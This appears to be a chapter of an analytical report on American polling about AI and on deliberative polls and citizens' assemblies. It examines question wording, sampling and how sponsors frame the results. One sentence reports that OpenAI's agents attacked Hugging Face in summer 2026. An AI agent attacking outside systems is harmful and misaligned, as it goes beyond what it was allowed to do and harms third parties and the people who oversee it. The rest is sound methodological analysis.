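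Americans were about as worried about AI in 2026 as in 2023, according to two repeated surveys. In Pew Research Center's polling (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, and it was 52 percent again in June 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, reports that 39 percent say AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025 but about the same as in 2023.

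### Who paid and who answered

Campaigners commission many of the polls that ask about bans and superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) campaigns on AI policy, and its *New Polling* (2026) introduces it alongside a sister advocacy organization, the AI Policy Network. Sponsors choose which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline, although their interest doesn't make the figures false. The best protection is the full questionnaire, and AIPI deserves credit for publishing its own.

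NORC recruits its survey panel by picking households at random from a list covering about 97 percent of those in the country, then contacting them by mail, email, telephone or a visit (AP-NORC 2026). Because every household on the list has a known chance of selection, statisticians can calculate how far the results are likely to be from the views of the whole population. Even so, most people refuse or drop out at some stage, and the cumulative response rate for AP-NORC's July 2026 survey was 7.4 percent.

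AIPI used an opt-in panel of people who had volunteered to take online surveys. It weighted the answers so that the sample matched the electorate on gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. Weighting can correct for having too many graduates, but it can't correct for a trait the pollster didn't measure. For instance, people who take surveys online may be more comfortable with technology than other voters. AIPI reports that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results. This is somewhat reassuring, but YouGov's panel also consists of volunteers.

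A poll's margin of error covers only random variation in who was sampled. It doesn't account for slanted wording or a panel that differs from the country in ways nobody has measured.

Pollsters also define the public differently. AP-NORC interviewed adults, Bryson Gillette's 2026 survey covered registered voters, and AIPI's covered likely voters. None included children, and surveys of voters also leave out resident noncitizens.

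### How the question shapes the answer

Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Fifty-three percent expected more harm, 34 percent expected more good, and 13 percent gave no opinion. Gallup offered a third answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent chose it, leaving 39 percent for more harm and 9 percent for more good. A campaigner can therefore cite Quinnipiac to say that most Americans think AI does more harm than good, and a company can cite Gallup to say that most do not. Gallup also asked about society in general rather than day-to-day life, but the middle answer probably accounts for much of the difference in results.

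A "not sure" answer can have a similar effect. In Pew's question on the pace of AI, 16 percent were unsure and 19 percent thought the pace was about right. AP-NORC's three answers account for 99 percent of its respondents, and 27 percent thought the pace was about right. Some people who have no view seem to say that things are about right when they can't easily say they don't know. A poll report that leaves out the unsure makes the public look more decided than it is.

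Some poll questions ask people to choose between two good things without saying how much of each is at stake. In a 2025 survey, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Four in five said yes, and 9 percent preferred faster development. Gallup noted that it had not asked which rules people wanted, so the result shows support for rules in general, not for any particular bill.

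The order of questions matters too, because an earlier question can put an idea in people's minds. Demand Progress (2025), a campaign group, asked 2,000 adults whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, such as developing biological or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users. It then asked whether companies should have to prove their systems are safe before release, and 76 percent said yes. Most people would probably have said yes anyway, but the survey can't show how many. A pollster can measure the effect by reversing the order for half the sample. Pew takes a related precaution when it asks about jobs, showing "more jobs" first to some respondents and "fewer jobs" first to others.

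Finally, a single percentage doesn't show how strongly people hold a view. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adult citizens conducted between June 16 and July 19. Sixty-one percent opposed having a data center near their home, and 44 percent opposed it strongly. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but only 38 percent were very concerned.

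### One survey, two opposite headlines

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. It described three ways of governing advanced AI and asked respondents to choose between them two at a time. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the full wording.

Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and the makers of AI models would face no new rules. Under mandatory standards, which the questionnaire calls "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build in protections against extreme risks, such as AI helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control. Under the ban, it would be illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until research had proved them safe. AIPI also asked about data centers in the respondent's own community, using a similar set of three options.

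| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Data centers with AI standards or with no AI rules | 73% | 6% | 20% |
| Data centers with AI standards or no new data centers | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| No new data centers or data centers with no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |

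Mandatory standards are the Condorcet winner among the three approaches to AI, meaning that they beat each of the other two in a one-on-one vote. A group doesn't always have a Condorcet winner, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Here the order is clear, with standards first, the ban second and no regulation last.

Sixty-three percent of voters chose a ban over no regulation, but only 21 percent chose a ban over standards. The difference comes entirely from the alternative offered, so supporters and opponents of a ban can each truthfully report the figure that suits them if they leave the alternative out. At least 42 percent of the sample must have chosen the ban over no regulation but not over standards. AIPI describes the 63 percent as more a rejection of no regulation than a call for prohibition, and the arithmetic supports that reading.

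The data-center questions follow the same pattern. Support for an identically worded ban fell from 57 percent to 38 percent when the alternative included AI standards instead of no regulation. The nine-point lead for regulated data centers is only just outside the margin of error. AIPI gives a margin of 4.2 points for a single share, but the margin for the gap between two shares is nearly double that. The 45-point lead for standards over a ban on more powerful AI is far too large for sampling error to explain.

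AIPI's own report makes this mistake when it states that 72 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans "accept a local data center offered alongside guardrails". Those figures come from a question in which the only alternative was a data center without AI rules, so respondents could not refuse a data center except by saying they were not sure. When they could refuse one, Republicans still preferred the regulated data center by 54 to 29 percent, but Democrats split evenly, at 44 percent each.

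The main result also deserves some caution. AIPI writes that it presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". Several other questions did include critics' warnings about red tape and slower innovation, but the three choices between standards, a ban and no regulation mention no costs of standards. In the published order, they also follow questions about bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This may have increased support for both standards and the ban at the expense of no regulation.

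A supporter of the ban could add that the standards option may not provide both safety and new AI. It would require companies to prevent AI from evading human control, and AIPI's report describes the view that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. If that view is right, strictly enforcing the standards would mean blocking the most powerful systems, which is roughly what the ban would do. Respondents may have chosen standards because they expected both safety and new AI. To find out, a pollster would have to ask what the government should do if no company could meet the standards.

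A Condorcet winner also beats only the other options that the pollster included. AIPI, for example, did not include a permanent ban on superintelligence or a treaty to slow AI development in every country.

### Agreeing that AI should wait and choosing a ban

Earlier in the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate" control of them, and 8 percent disagreed. That proposal sounds a lot like the ban that 21 percent chose over standards. Since 66 percent chose standards, at least 48 percent of the sample must have agreed with the proposal and then chosen standards over a ban.

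This is partly because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, out of politeness or to finish the survey faster. A statement also presents only one side. In an older experiment, Pew asked people whether the best way to ensure peace is through military strength, and 55 percent agreed. When Pew offered a choice between military strength and diplomacy, only 33 percent chose military strength. For these reasons, AIPI's 82 percent is probably too high, although a clear majority would remain even if a fifth of the sample had agreed out of habit.

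But the two questions also cover different things. The statement concerns AI smarter than humans, whereas the ban would cover anything more powerful than current systems, including a slightly better chatbot. The statement is about what companies should do, and a person can agree with it without wanting to make the alternative a crime. Someone who wants proof of control before anyone builds superhuman AI could also reasonably choose the standards option, because it mentions human control. So these respondents weren't necessarily confused. Most of them seem to want a condition on the most dangerous systems without stopping everything in the meantime.

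The polling firm Data for Progress got a very different result for an even stricter policy. In September 2026, it asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, 68 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. The poll asked about this proposal alone, so the implied alternative was doing nothing, and the 68 percent is best compared with the 63 percent who preferred AIPI's ban to no regulation. Support for strict rules may also have grown over the summer, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The bill also combines a pause with a permanent ban, so respondents who liked only one of them had to accept or reject both.

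### Answers from people without a settled opinion

Using polls to learn what the public thinks assumes that respondents have opinions on the questions, which the political scientist Philip Converse doubted. He studied Americans who were asked the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and found that on a typical issue only about 65% took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

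If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have drifted further apart over four years than over two. Their answers didn't follow this pattern on one question, about whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views on it and the rest answered more or less at random. He called such answers "non-attitudes".

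George Bishop and his colleagues later asked people in Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Other political scientists think Converse overstated his case. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions can produce unstable answers even from people with stable views.

Some opinions about AI look firmer than others. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, only 1 percent did not say whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that 33 percent were not sure whether the United States or China was ahead. Most people know how they feel about AI, but many are unsure of facts that matter for policy, such as whether a pause would let China take the lead.

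Views on data centers have been less settled. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found Americans split almost evenly, with 36 percent in favor of a data center in their community, 32 percent against and 32 percent unsure. Annenberg's measure of opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months of 2026. People may have been learning about data centers or following a loud political campaign, and the percentages alone don't show which.

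Stable totals can also hide large shifts within groups. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans in late 2024 were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, after the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the figures were 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans, while overall confidence had barely changed. Many respondents may have been judging the government that oversees AI at least as much as the technology. That is reasonable, but it means their answers could reverse after the next election.

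One remedy is to inform people before asking them. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, included a briefing in its August 2025 questionnaire on AI that cited published research on economic growth and jobs and described misuses such as fake videos and the theft of private data. In surveys of this type, respondents also read arguments for and against a proposal and rate how convincing each one is before giving their own view. This makes it harder to answer without thinking and shows people the drawbacks that a one-line question leaves out.

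The drawback is that somebody has to write the briefing, which is manageable for a proposal to label fake videos but much harder for superintelligence, where experts disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is negligible or greater than one in ten. Because respondents have just read several pages about AI and most of the public has not, their answers are better evidence of what people would think if they knew more than of what they think now. Respondents also read the material alone, whereas participants in a deliberative poll can question experts and discuss the issue with one another.

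### What a poll can establish

Polls are better evidence against a claim of public consent than for one. If a company claimed that Americans had given it a mandate to build superintelligence as fast as it could, the polls would be enough to reject the claim, because 64 percent think AI is already developing too fast, 8 percent think it is developing too slowly, and 58 percent oppose companies building superintelligence at all. None of the weaknesses described above is large enough to change that conclusion.

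The polls don't give the companies' strictest critics a mandate either. Public Citizen's statement that voters overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment goes well beyond what Quinnipiac and CBS News found. Only 30 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop, and CBS News's headline finding was that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The polls best support campaigners for mandatory standards, because standards won against both alternatives in AIPI's survey and 86 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards even if those standards slowed development.

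Polls can also show roughly how large a minority is. The 30 percent who told Quinnipiac that companies should stop correspond to about 80 million American adults, too many to dismiss as a fringe. But they are not all principled objectors. The option they chose would let development resume once somebody could evaluate its safety, which might satisfy many of them. To count the principled objectors, a pollster could ask opponents whether they would still object if independent scientists agreed that the system was safe and its benefits were widely shared.

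These surveys do not show informed agreement to any specific risk. Pollsters did not name a particular system, specify who would control it, or give a probability of disaster for respondents to accept or refuse. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving at about the right pace has not agreed to a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe, and may never have heard that some developers think the chance is higher.

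## Deliberative polls on AI

Many people answer survey questions about AI that they have hardly thought about. James Fishkin, a political scientist who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, designed the deliberative poll to find out what people think once they have learned about an issue and discussed it. He ran the first one in Britain in 1994, on crime. In the fall of 2025, his lab ran at least three on AI, two of them with companies that sell it.

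### How the method works

The organizers of a deliberative poll survey a random sample of the public. They then give the participants a briefing, vetted by an outside advisory committee, with arguments for and against each proposal. The participants discuss the proposals in small groups, and each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. The participants then answer the same survey again. A control group answers the survey both times but gets no briefing and joins no discussion. If the participants' views shift and the control group's don't, the event, rather than something in the news, probably caused the shift.

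Participants answer the second survey individually, so unlike members of a citizens' assembly, they don't have to reach a joint verdict or write recommendations.

The lab now holds most of these discussions by video, with software as the moderator. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes rooms of five to 12 people in which each speaker has up to 45 seconds per turn and the group can vote to move on.

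Fishkin claims that the method shows what a public would think under good conditions. He said a 2023 poll on chatbots "revealed the public's considered judgments", according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, an announcement from the center that houses the lab. For everyone who didn't take part, though, this is hypothetical consent at best, because they haven't read the briefing, questioned the experts or been asked anything. The participants did hear the arguments, but they gave opinions on some proposals, not permission to carry them out.

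To narrow this gap, Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin once proposed a "Deliberation Day", described in *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, when the whole country would talk in small groups a few weeks before a national election. The voters themselves would then have deliberated, and the election could authorize a decision. A deliberative poll of a few hundred people can advise a government or a company, but it can't replace deliberation by the whole electorate or an election.

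### Who takes part

A random sample of the public is hard to get when participation takes a weekend. In October 2023 Meta and the lab held a Community Forum, Meta's name for its deliberative polls, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the United States, YouGov interviewed 4,082 members of its opt-in panel, of whom 1,357 were interested in taking part. The organizers invited 968 of these and kept the other 389 as controls. 393 people deliberated, fewer than one in ten of those interviewed.

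Chang and colleagues weighted the American results by age, gender, race and education, and concluded that they were "generalizable to the general population". That is too confident, because people who would spend a weekend discussing chatbots for Meta may have different attitudes from people who would not. They also compared the participants' opinions with a control group's, but everyone in the control group had said they were interested too, so the comparison can't detect this difference.

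The bias could run in either direction. People who think Meta should not be building these systems may see no point in advising it on their design. But strong opinions can also motivate people to take part, and the lab pays participants, which helps to attract those with no particular interest. The organizers could find out which way the bias runs by comparing participants' first-survey answers with those of everyone YouGov interviewed.

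### Meta's forums, 2023 to 2025

Participants in the 2023 forum considered 38 proposals on the principles that should guide how chatbots deal with users, including whether a chatbot should say that it is a bot and whether people should be allowed to use one for romantic relationships. They could therefore reject particular uses of chatbots, but they were not asked whether Meta should build chatbots at all. Meta had also chosen the four countries, all of which have many Meta users.

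A 2024 forum on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, included participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, it asked how agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact. These questions, too, assume that the agents will exist.

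In November 2025 Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 319 Americans to discuss AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The lab (2026) published the participants' answers from before and after the discussion. The table shows the answers for five of the proposals. It leaves out people who placed themselves in the middle, so the rows don't add up to 100.

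| Proposal | Support | Oppose | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses record only when I tell them to | 72.5% → 85.5% | 8.5% → 3.4% | 10.0% → 1.9% |
| The glasses always watch and decide for themselves when to record | 18.2% → 16.0% | 54.7% → 72.7% | 13.3% → 3.9% |
| People decide for themselves how to use them in public | 59.2% → 67.9% | 19.0% → 17.9% | 10.7% → 1.7% |
| Governments decide how people use them in public | 31.6% → 38.9% | 48.8% → 46.4% | 10.6% → 3.2% |
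| No rules for using them in public | 35.8% → 24.3% | 47.9% → 64.5% | 8.3% → 0.4% |

Opposition to glasses that record on their own initiative rose by 18 points, so a company-sponsored forum can produce results unwelcome to a company with ambitious plans for its product. Participants worried about bystanders who had not agreed to be recorded, but none of the proposals on public use would have banned the glasses from public places. A participant who wanted such a ban could oppose letting wearers, companies, governments or the AI itself decide, and also oppose having no rules, but the results would still not show that she opposed the glasses.

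The forums also provide a rare measure of how informed opinion has changed. Before deliberating in 2023, 49.8 percent of the American participants thought AI had a positive effect on their lives, and 54.4 percent thought so afterward. In 2025 the figures were 38.2 and 47.2 percent. Deliberation made both groups more positive, but the 2025 group was still less positive after deliberating than the 2023 group had been before. The comparison is rough because the 2023 forum was about chatbots and the 2025 forum was about glasses.

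Participants became more positive in all ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, by between 1 point (South Africa) and 12 points (Turkey). Perhaps people like AI better when they understand it. Spending days discussing how a product should work may also make people more comfortable with it. In 2023 the share of American participants who had ever used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5 to 71.3 percent during the exercise, so some of them seem to have tried the technology as part of it.

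Participants learned more about some topics than others. After the event on glasses, 79 percent could identify an accurate description of frontier AI, up from 51 percent, but only 13 percent could say what kind of data large language models use, up from 12 percent. That level of understanding is probably enough for judging when glasses should record, but a public asked to accept a risk of catastrophe would need to understand a good deal more about how these systems work and fail.

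### The Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents

Also in November 2025, the lab held a forum on AI agents with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The 503 participants came from the United States and India. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI*, which announced the results, lists the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian universities among those who checked the briefing. Their review is a safeguard because it stops the sponsors from writing the arguments for both sides.

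An outside check on the briefing doesn't change the questions participants are asked, however. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists two: "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Neither invites the answer that companies should not release agents. Participants favored agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these riskier uses if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted to be told when they were dealing with an agent.

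These are useful findings about product design, which is much of what the organizers wanted. When Stanford CDDRL announced the forum, it said the exercise would "improve product market fit" and help to build "trust and legitimacy with users". It is reasonable to expect that asking people what they want from a product will improve its design, but legitimacy requires more than that. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that advised the forum, acknowledged in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that "deployment is happening right now, and decisions are de facto being made".

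In its account of the forum, Meta doesn't name any product it changed as a result. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the participants' views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", namely security, privacy and safeguards. That may well be true, but a company could say it after almost any result. An example of a plan that a sponsor dropped after the forum would be more informative.

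Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, said a 2026 forum would follow with more companies and a broader agenda. In summer 2026, the lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* still listed only the 2025 Industry-Wide Forum among the lab's AI polls.

### The National Deliberation on AI Policies

In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab organized a poll with questions drawn from Colorado's AI act rather than from a product. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, and the legal duties of the companies that build and use it.

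The act covered systems that make or influence important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), a business using a high-risk system had to assess its impact, notify people before using it to make a consequential decision about them, tell them of their right to opt out of profiling, and explain the decision afterward. These are conditions on using AI, so a poll built around them mainly tests which conditions people want. A participant who believed that no machine should ever decide who gets a home would have found little in the act to support.

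This narrow agenda is easier to defend than the companies' agendas, because legislators had already passed the act and the open question was whether to keep its terms. But even unanimous support for the act's safeguards would not have shown that participants wanted landlords to use algorithms.

The Colorado sample is also very small, at 52 people. If 65 percent of them support something, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the true figure for the state could be anywhere from 52 to 78 percent. For the national sample of 202, the margin is about 7 points.

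Colorado replaced the act in 2026, but a different group worked out the replacement. In the same month as the poll, Governor Jared Polis assembled a working group of industry, civil rights and privacy experts. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026), it met behind closed doors and reached unanimous agreement in March. Rice (2026) writes in *SB 189* that the original act's sponsor introduced a new bill within weeks, and that the group's proposals were meant to reduce the burden on businesses while protecting consumers. There was nothing improper in this, because the legislature, unlike the poll's participants, was entitled to decide for Coloradans. But the poll can't be cited as public approval of the new law, since the participants had discussed the old one.

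### What happens to a minority in discussion

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002) that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leaned. If most people in a room mildly favor AI agents, most of the arguments they hear will favor agents, including some that are new to each of them. People also want the group's approval, so they adjust what they say to fit in. Dissenters hear few arguments for their own side and may find it awkward to make any.

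Fishkin replies in *When the People Speak* (2009) that Sunstein's evidence comes from groups unlike those in a deliberative poll. A deliberative poll assigns people to rooms at random, so like-minded people don't sort themselves together. The briefing and the experts supply arguments for both sides even if nobody in the room would have made them. A moderator keeps the loudest people from dominating, and participants answer the final survey privately, so nobody has to conform to a group verdict.

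These are good answers when opinion is fairly evenly divided, but they protect a small minority less well. Suppose a tenth of the public objects to a deployment on principle, and the organizers assign people at random to rooms of ten. About 35 percent of the rooms will have no objector, and another 39 percent will have exactly one. In a room without an objector, the briefing can still state the objection, but probably not with the conviction of someone who holds it. In a room with only one, the other nine can vote to move on to the next item. After the forum on AI glasses, a fifth of the participants agreed that the software "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions".

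The research on polarization doesn't settle the dispute. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers that split roughly evenly between those in which deliberation increased polarization and those in which it reduced it. They therefore measured opinion mixing, which is how much people change places relative to one another. If everyone moves two points toward approval, the average changes but the same people remain the most skeptical, so no mixing has occurred. Mixing does occur when some skeptics and supporters switch sides, even if the average and the spread stay the same.

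The study measured mixing with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of participants. Tau is the share of pairs in which the person who was more favorable before the event was still more favorable afterward, minus the share in which the order reversed. It equals 1 if every pair keeps its order and is about 0 if the second set of answers is unrelated to the first.

On the typical question in Meta's 2023 forum, tau was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group, so about 34 percent of pairs of participants reversed their order, compared with 31 percent of pairs of controls. Tau was lower for participants on 41 of the 44 questions, and on 69 of 71 in an earlier Meta forum with more than 6,000 participants in 32 countries.

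Goyal and colleagues take the extra mixing as a sign that people really reconsidered. They may be right, but the extra mixing is small. Most of the mixing also occurred among people who only answered the survey twice, as Converse would have expected.

The extra mixing has another possible explanation. In a third event, a 2021 discussion of political and economic reforms with 617 participants from American colleges, the researchers compared what people said in each room with how the room's opinions changed. Where speakers were more supportive of a proposal, the room moved further toward it, including members who had said nothing on the topic. If rooms move toward whatever their members happen to say, people in different rooms will change places partly by chance. Rooms moved more when speakers supported their views with examples or anecdotes, which suggests that reasons mattered as well as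 the number of people speaking in favor. But the event had no control group, and people may have spoken in favor of a proposal because the briefing had already convinced them.

Deliberation did not reliably produce agreement either. In the 32-country forum, participants' opinions became more spread out on 28 of the 71 questions, compared with only two in the control group. In the 2023 forum on chatbots, the spread grew on four of 44 questions. Some disagreements get sharper when people understand them better, so organizers can't assume that informing people will reduce their objections.

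### When support rises from 45 to 65 percent

In a hypothetical deliberative poll, 100 people consider whether a company may release a powerful AI agent. Before deliberating, 45 support the release, 40 oppose it and 15 are undecided. Afterward, 65 support it and 35 oppose it. The company announces that support rises by 20 points once people know the facts. Two different sets of changes could have produced this result.

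| View before the event | If few change sides: support afterward | Oppose afterward | If many change sides: support afterward | Oppose afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 supporters | 45 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| 40 opponents | 5 | 35 | 25 | 15 |
| 15 undecided | 15 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 65 | 35 |

If few people changed sides, the event mostly helped undecided people make up their minds, and nearly all the opponents still opposed the release after hearing the case for the agent. If many changed sides, 25 of the 40 original opponents were open to persuasion, but a third of the original supporters turned against the release when they learned more about it.

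The forum on AI glasses looks more like the case in which few people change sides. Support for letting people decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public rose by 8.7 points, while the share with no opinion fell by 9 points and opposition by only 1.1. The average rating on the 0-to-10 scale hardly moved. But these are net changes, which could hide larger movements in both directions. Only a table like the one above, which follows the same people from one survey to the next, would show how many people changed sides.

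In both versions, the remaining 35 percent have read the briefing, questioned the experts and listened to people who disagree with them, so the company can't attribute their opposition to ignorance. They are therefore much better evidence of a lasting minority than the 55 percent who did not support the release at the start. If the sample is representative, they correspond to more than 90 million American adults.

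The 65 percent cannot consent for those who object. The result does not show why they object, how many do so on principle, or whether they would accept losing a vote.

The result doesn't show that the public supports the release, either, because support among people who didn't take part is presumably still about 45 percent. If support in the control group also rose, say to 50 percent, something other than the event probably accounts for about 5 of the 20 points.

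### Signs of a misused deliberative poll

The method is a good one, and a well-run deliberative poll is better evidence of informed opinion than a one-line survey question. But it is also expensive and looks impressive, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants to claim public backing. Some signs should make a reader suspicious:

- The agenda leaves no room for refusal. The lab's July 2026 symposium was about the "challenges and obstacles people face in adopting AI", a description that treats reluctance as something to overcome. A poll designed in that spirit can improve a product but can't show that people want it.
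- The control group is missing, or the organizers don't use it. The report on AI glasses compares participants with controls only before the event, so readers can't tell how much of the later change was due to deliberation.
- The summary leaves out the dissenters. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* sums up the 2023 and 2024 forums by saying that "people are open to various use cases" of chatbots if properly informed. Some were and some weren't, and the sentence gives no idea how many.
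- The findings come without percentages. Both Meta's and Stanford's summaries of the Industry-Wide Forum say what participants "favored" or "supported", which could mean 52 percent or 92.
- Many people dropped out. In an Indian deliberative poll on AI that Serban, in *Deliberating AI in India*, describes, 570 people were in the participant and control groups and 271 completed the final survey. Those who leave may be the ones who disliked where the discussion was going.
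- The sponsor never said beforehand what it would do with an unwelcome answer. A company that promises to delay a release if a majority still objects after deliberating has taken a risk by asking. Without some such promise, it can publish the results it likes and carry on as planned.

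## Citizens' assemblies on AI and earlier technologies

A citizens' assembly is a panel of people chosen by lot who hear evidence on an issue, deliberate and write recommendations together. Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, the members have to settle on a text. They can propose things the organizers never thought of, but the finished text may not show how many of them disagreed with it.

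Political theorists call selection by lot "sortition". Ancient Athens filled its council this way, and many countries still choose jurors by lot. Organizers of modern citizens' assemblies usually hold two draws. They write to thousands of randomly chosen addresses asking for volunteers, then draw again from the volunteers, adjusting the odds so that the panel matches the population in age, sex, education and region. Brennan and Freiman note in *Demographic Tokenism in Lottocracy* that supporters see this match as a virtue of sortition.

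The members then meet for several days. They question experts, work in small groups and draft proposals, which the whole assembly amends and votes on.

### From 7,000 letters to 40 members

In November 2025 the AI center at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the recruitment in enough detail to show who dropped out.

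| Stage | People | Share of those invited | With a university degree | On the political right (8–10 on a 0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received a letter | 7,000 | 100% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Answered the questionnaire | 734 | 10.5% | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| Willing and free for four days | 177 | 2.5% | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 0.6% | 37.5% | 8.1% |

Most of the drop-off came at the start, when 6,266 people, or nine in ten, did not reply to the invitation. Their views are unknown. The organizers attributed the low response partly to short deadlines and partly to the subject, which may have discouraged people who felt they knew too little about AI.

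The group changed again when the organizers asked for two whole weekends. The volunteers were better educated than the people who had only answered the questionnaire, and a smaller share of them were on the right. The organizers' second draw overcorrected the imbalance in education and partly corrected the political one. A percentage point means very little in a panel this small, where the 8.1 percent on the right were three people. One member in five came from the small canton of Jura.

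The second draw took account of canton, sex, age, education and politics, but not of views on AI. The organizers had asked about these in the questionnaire, and 37 percent of respondents had a positive view of AI and 31 percent a negative one. They could have used those answers to balance the panel, or at least published a comparison of the 40 members' views with those of the 734 respondents. Without one, we can't tell whether people who dislike AI were as willing as others to spend four days at an AI center.

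The center's announcement, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, describes the members as "40 randomly selected citizens" who represent the diversity of the population. The organizers drew names at random twice, but the second draw included only people who had replied and volunteered.

### How the Swiss members reached 20 proposals

The members began with a talk by Marcel Salathé, a professor at the center, and a discussion with two members of the national parliament. After further hearings they listed the issues that mattered to them and held a preference vote, which left eight clusters. On the third day they merged some of these and dropped one as a separate topic, leaving five. Five working groups each drafted proposals on one issue. On the last day the full assembly debated the drafts, voted where it had to choose between them, and edited the wording on a large screen.

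The assembly produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. In the preamble, the members rejected an "all-AI" world and asked that everyone remain free not to use AI. They also called for long-term research funding and named EPFL as one possible recipient. That may well have been their own view, since universities were the most trusted institutions in the questionnaire, but the recommendation is awkward because EPFL organized, hosted and partly paid for the assembly.

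The report contains no vote counts. A proposal that passed by 21 votes to 19 would look the same as one that all 40 members supported, and a proposal to stop some kind of AI development could have won 15 votes without appearing in the report. In the exit survey, which 39 members completed, nobody rated the final report negatively. This suggests that no one was badly unhappy with it, but members may have voted against parts of a report they were satisfied with overall.

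On average, the members also said they viewed AI more favorably by the end. The report calls the shift statistically significant but does not give its size. There was no control group, and the members had spent four days with people who work on AI, so the shift might reflect better information, the influence of those people, or both. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which makes it unlikely that EPFL openly promoted AI.

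### The chance that a minority has no member

Even if everyone who received a letter had been willing to serve, a panel of 40 could easily have included nobody from a small minority. If a group makes up a share p of the population, each randomly chosen member has a probability of 1 − p of coming from outside it, so the chance that all n members do is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Minority's share of the population | Chance of no member on a panel of 40 | On a panel of 60 | On a panel of 100 |
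|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 55% | 37% |
| 2% | 45% | 30% | 13% |
| 5% | 13% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |

Two percent of French-speaking Switzerland is roughly 40,000 people, and a random panel of 40 would include none of them almost half the time. The panel would need 149 members to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

A group that makes up 10 percent of the public will nearly always have somebody on the panel, but the calculation assumes that its members are as willing to serve as everyone else. If they are half as willing, they make up only about 5.3 percent of the volunteers, and the chance that none of them is chosen rises from 1.5 percent to about 11 percent. Objectors might stay away because they think the assembly will lend respectability to something they oppose. Quotas for age and education do not correct for this, because a young graduate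 who likes AI can fill the place of a young graduate who rejects it.

### The Belgian panel of 2024

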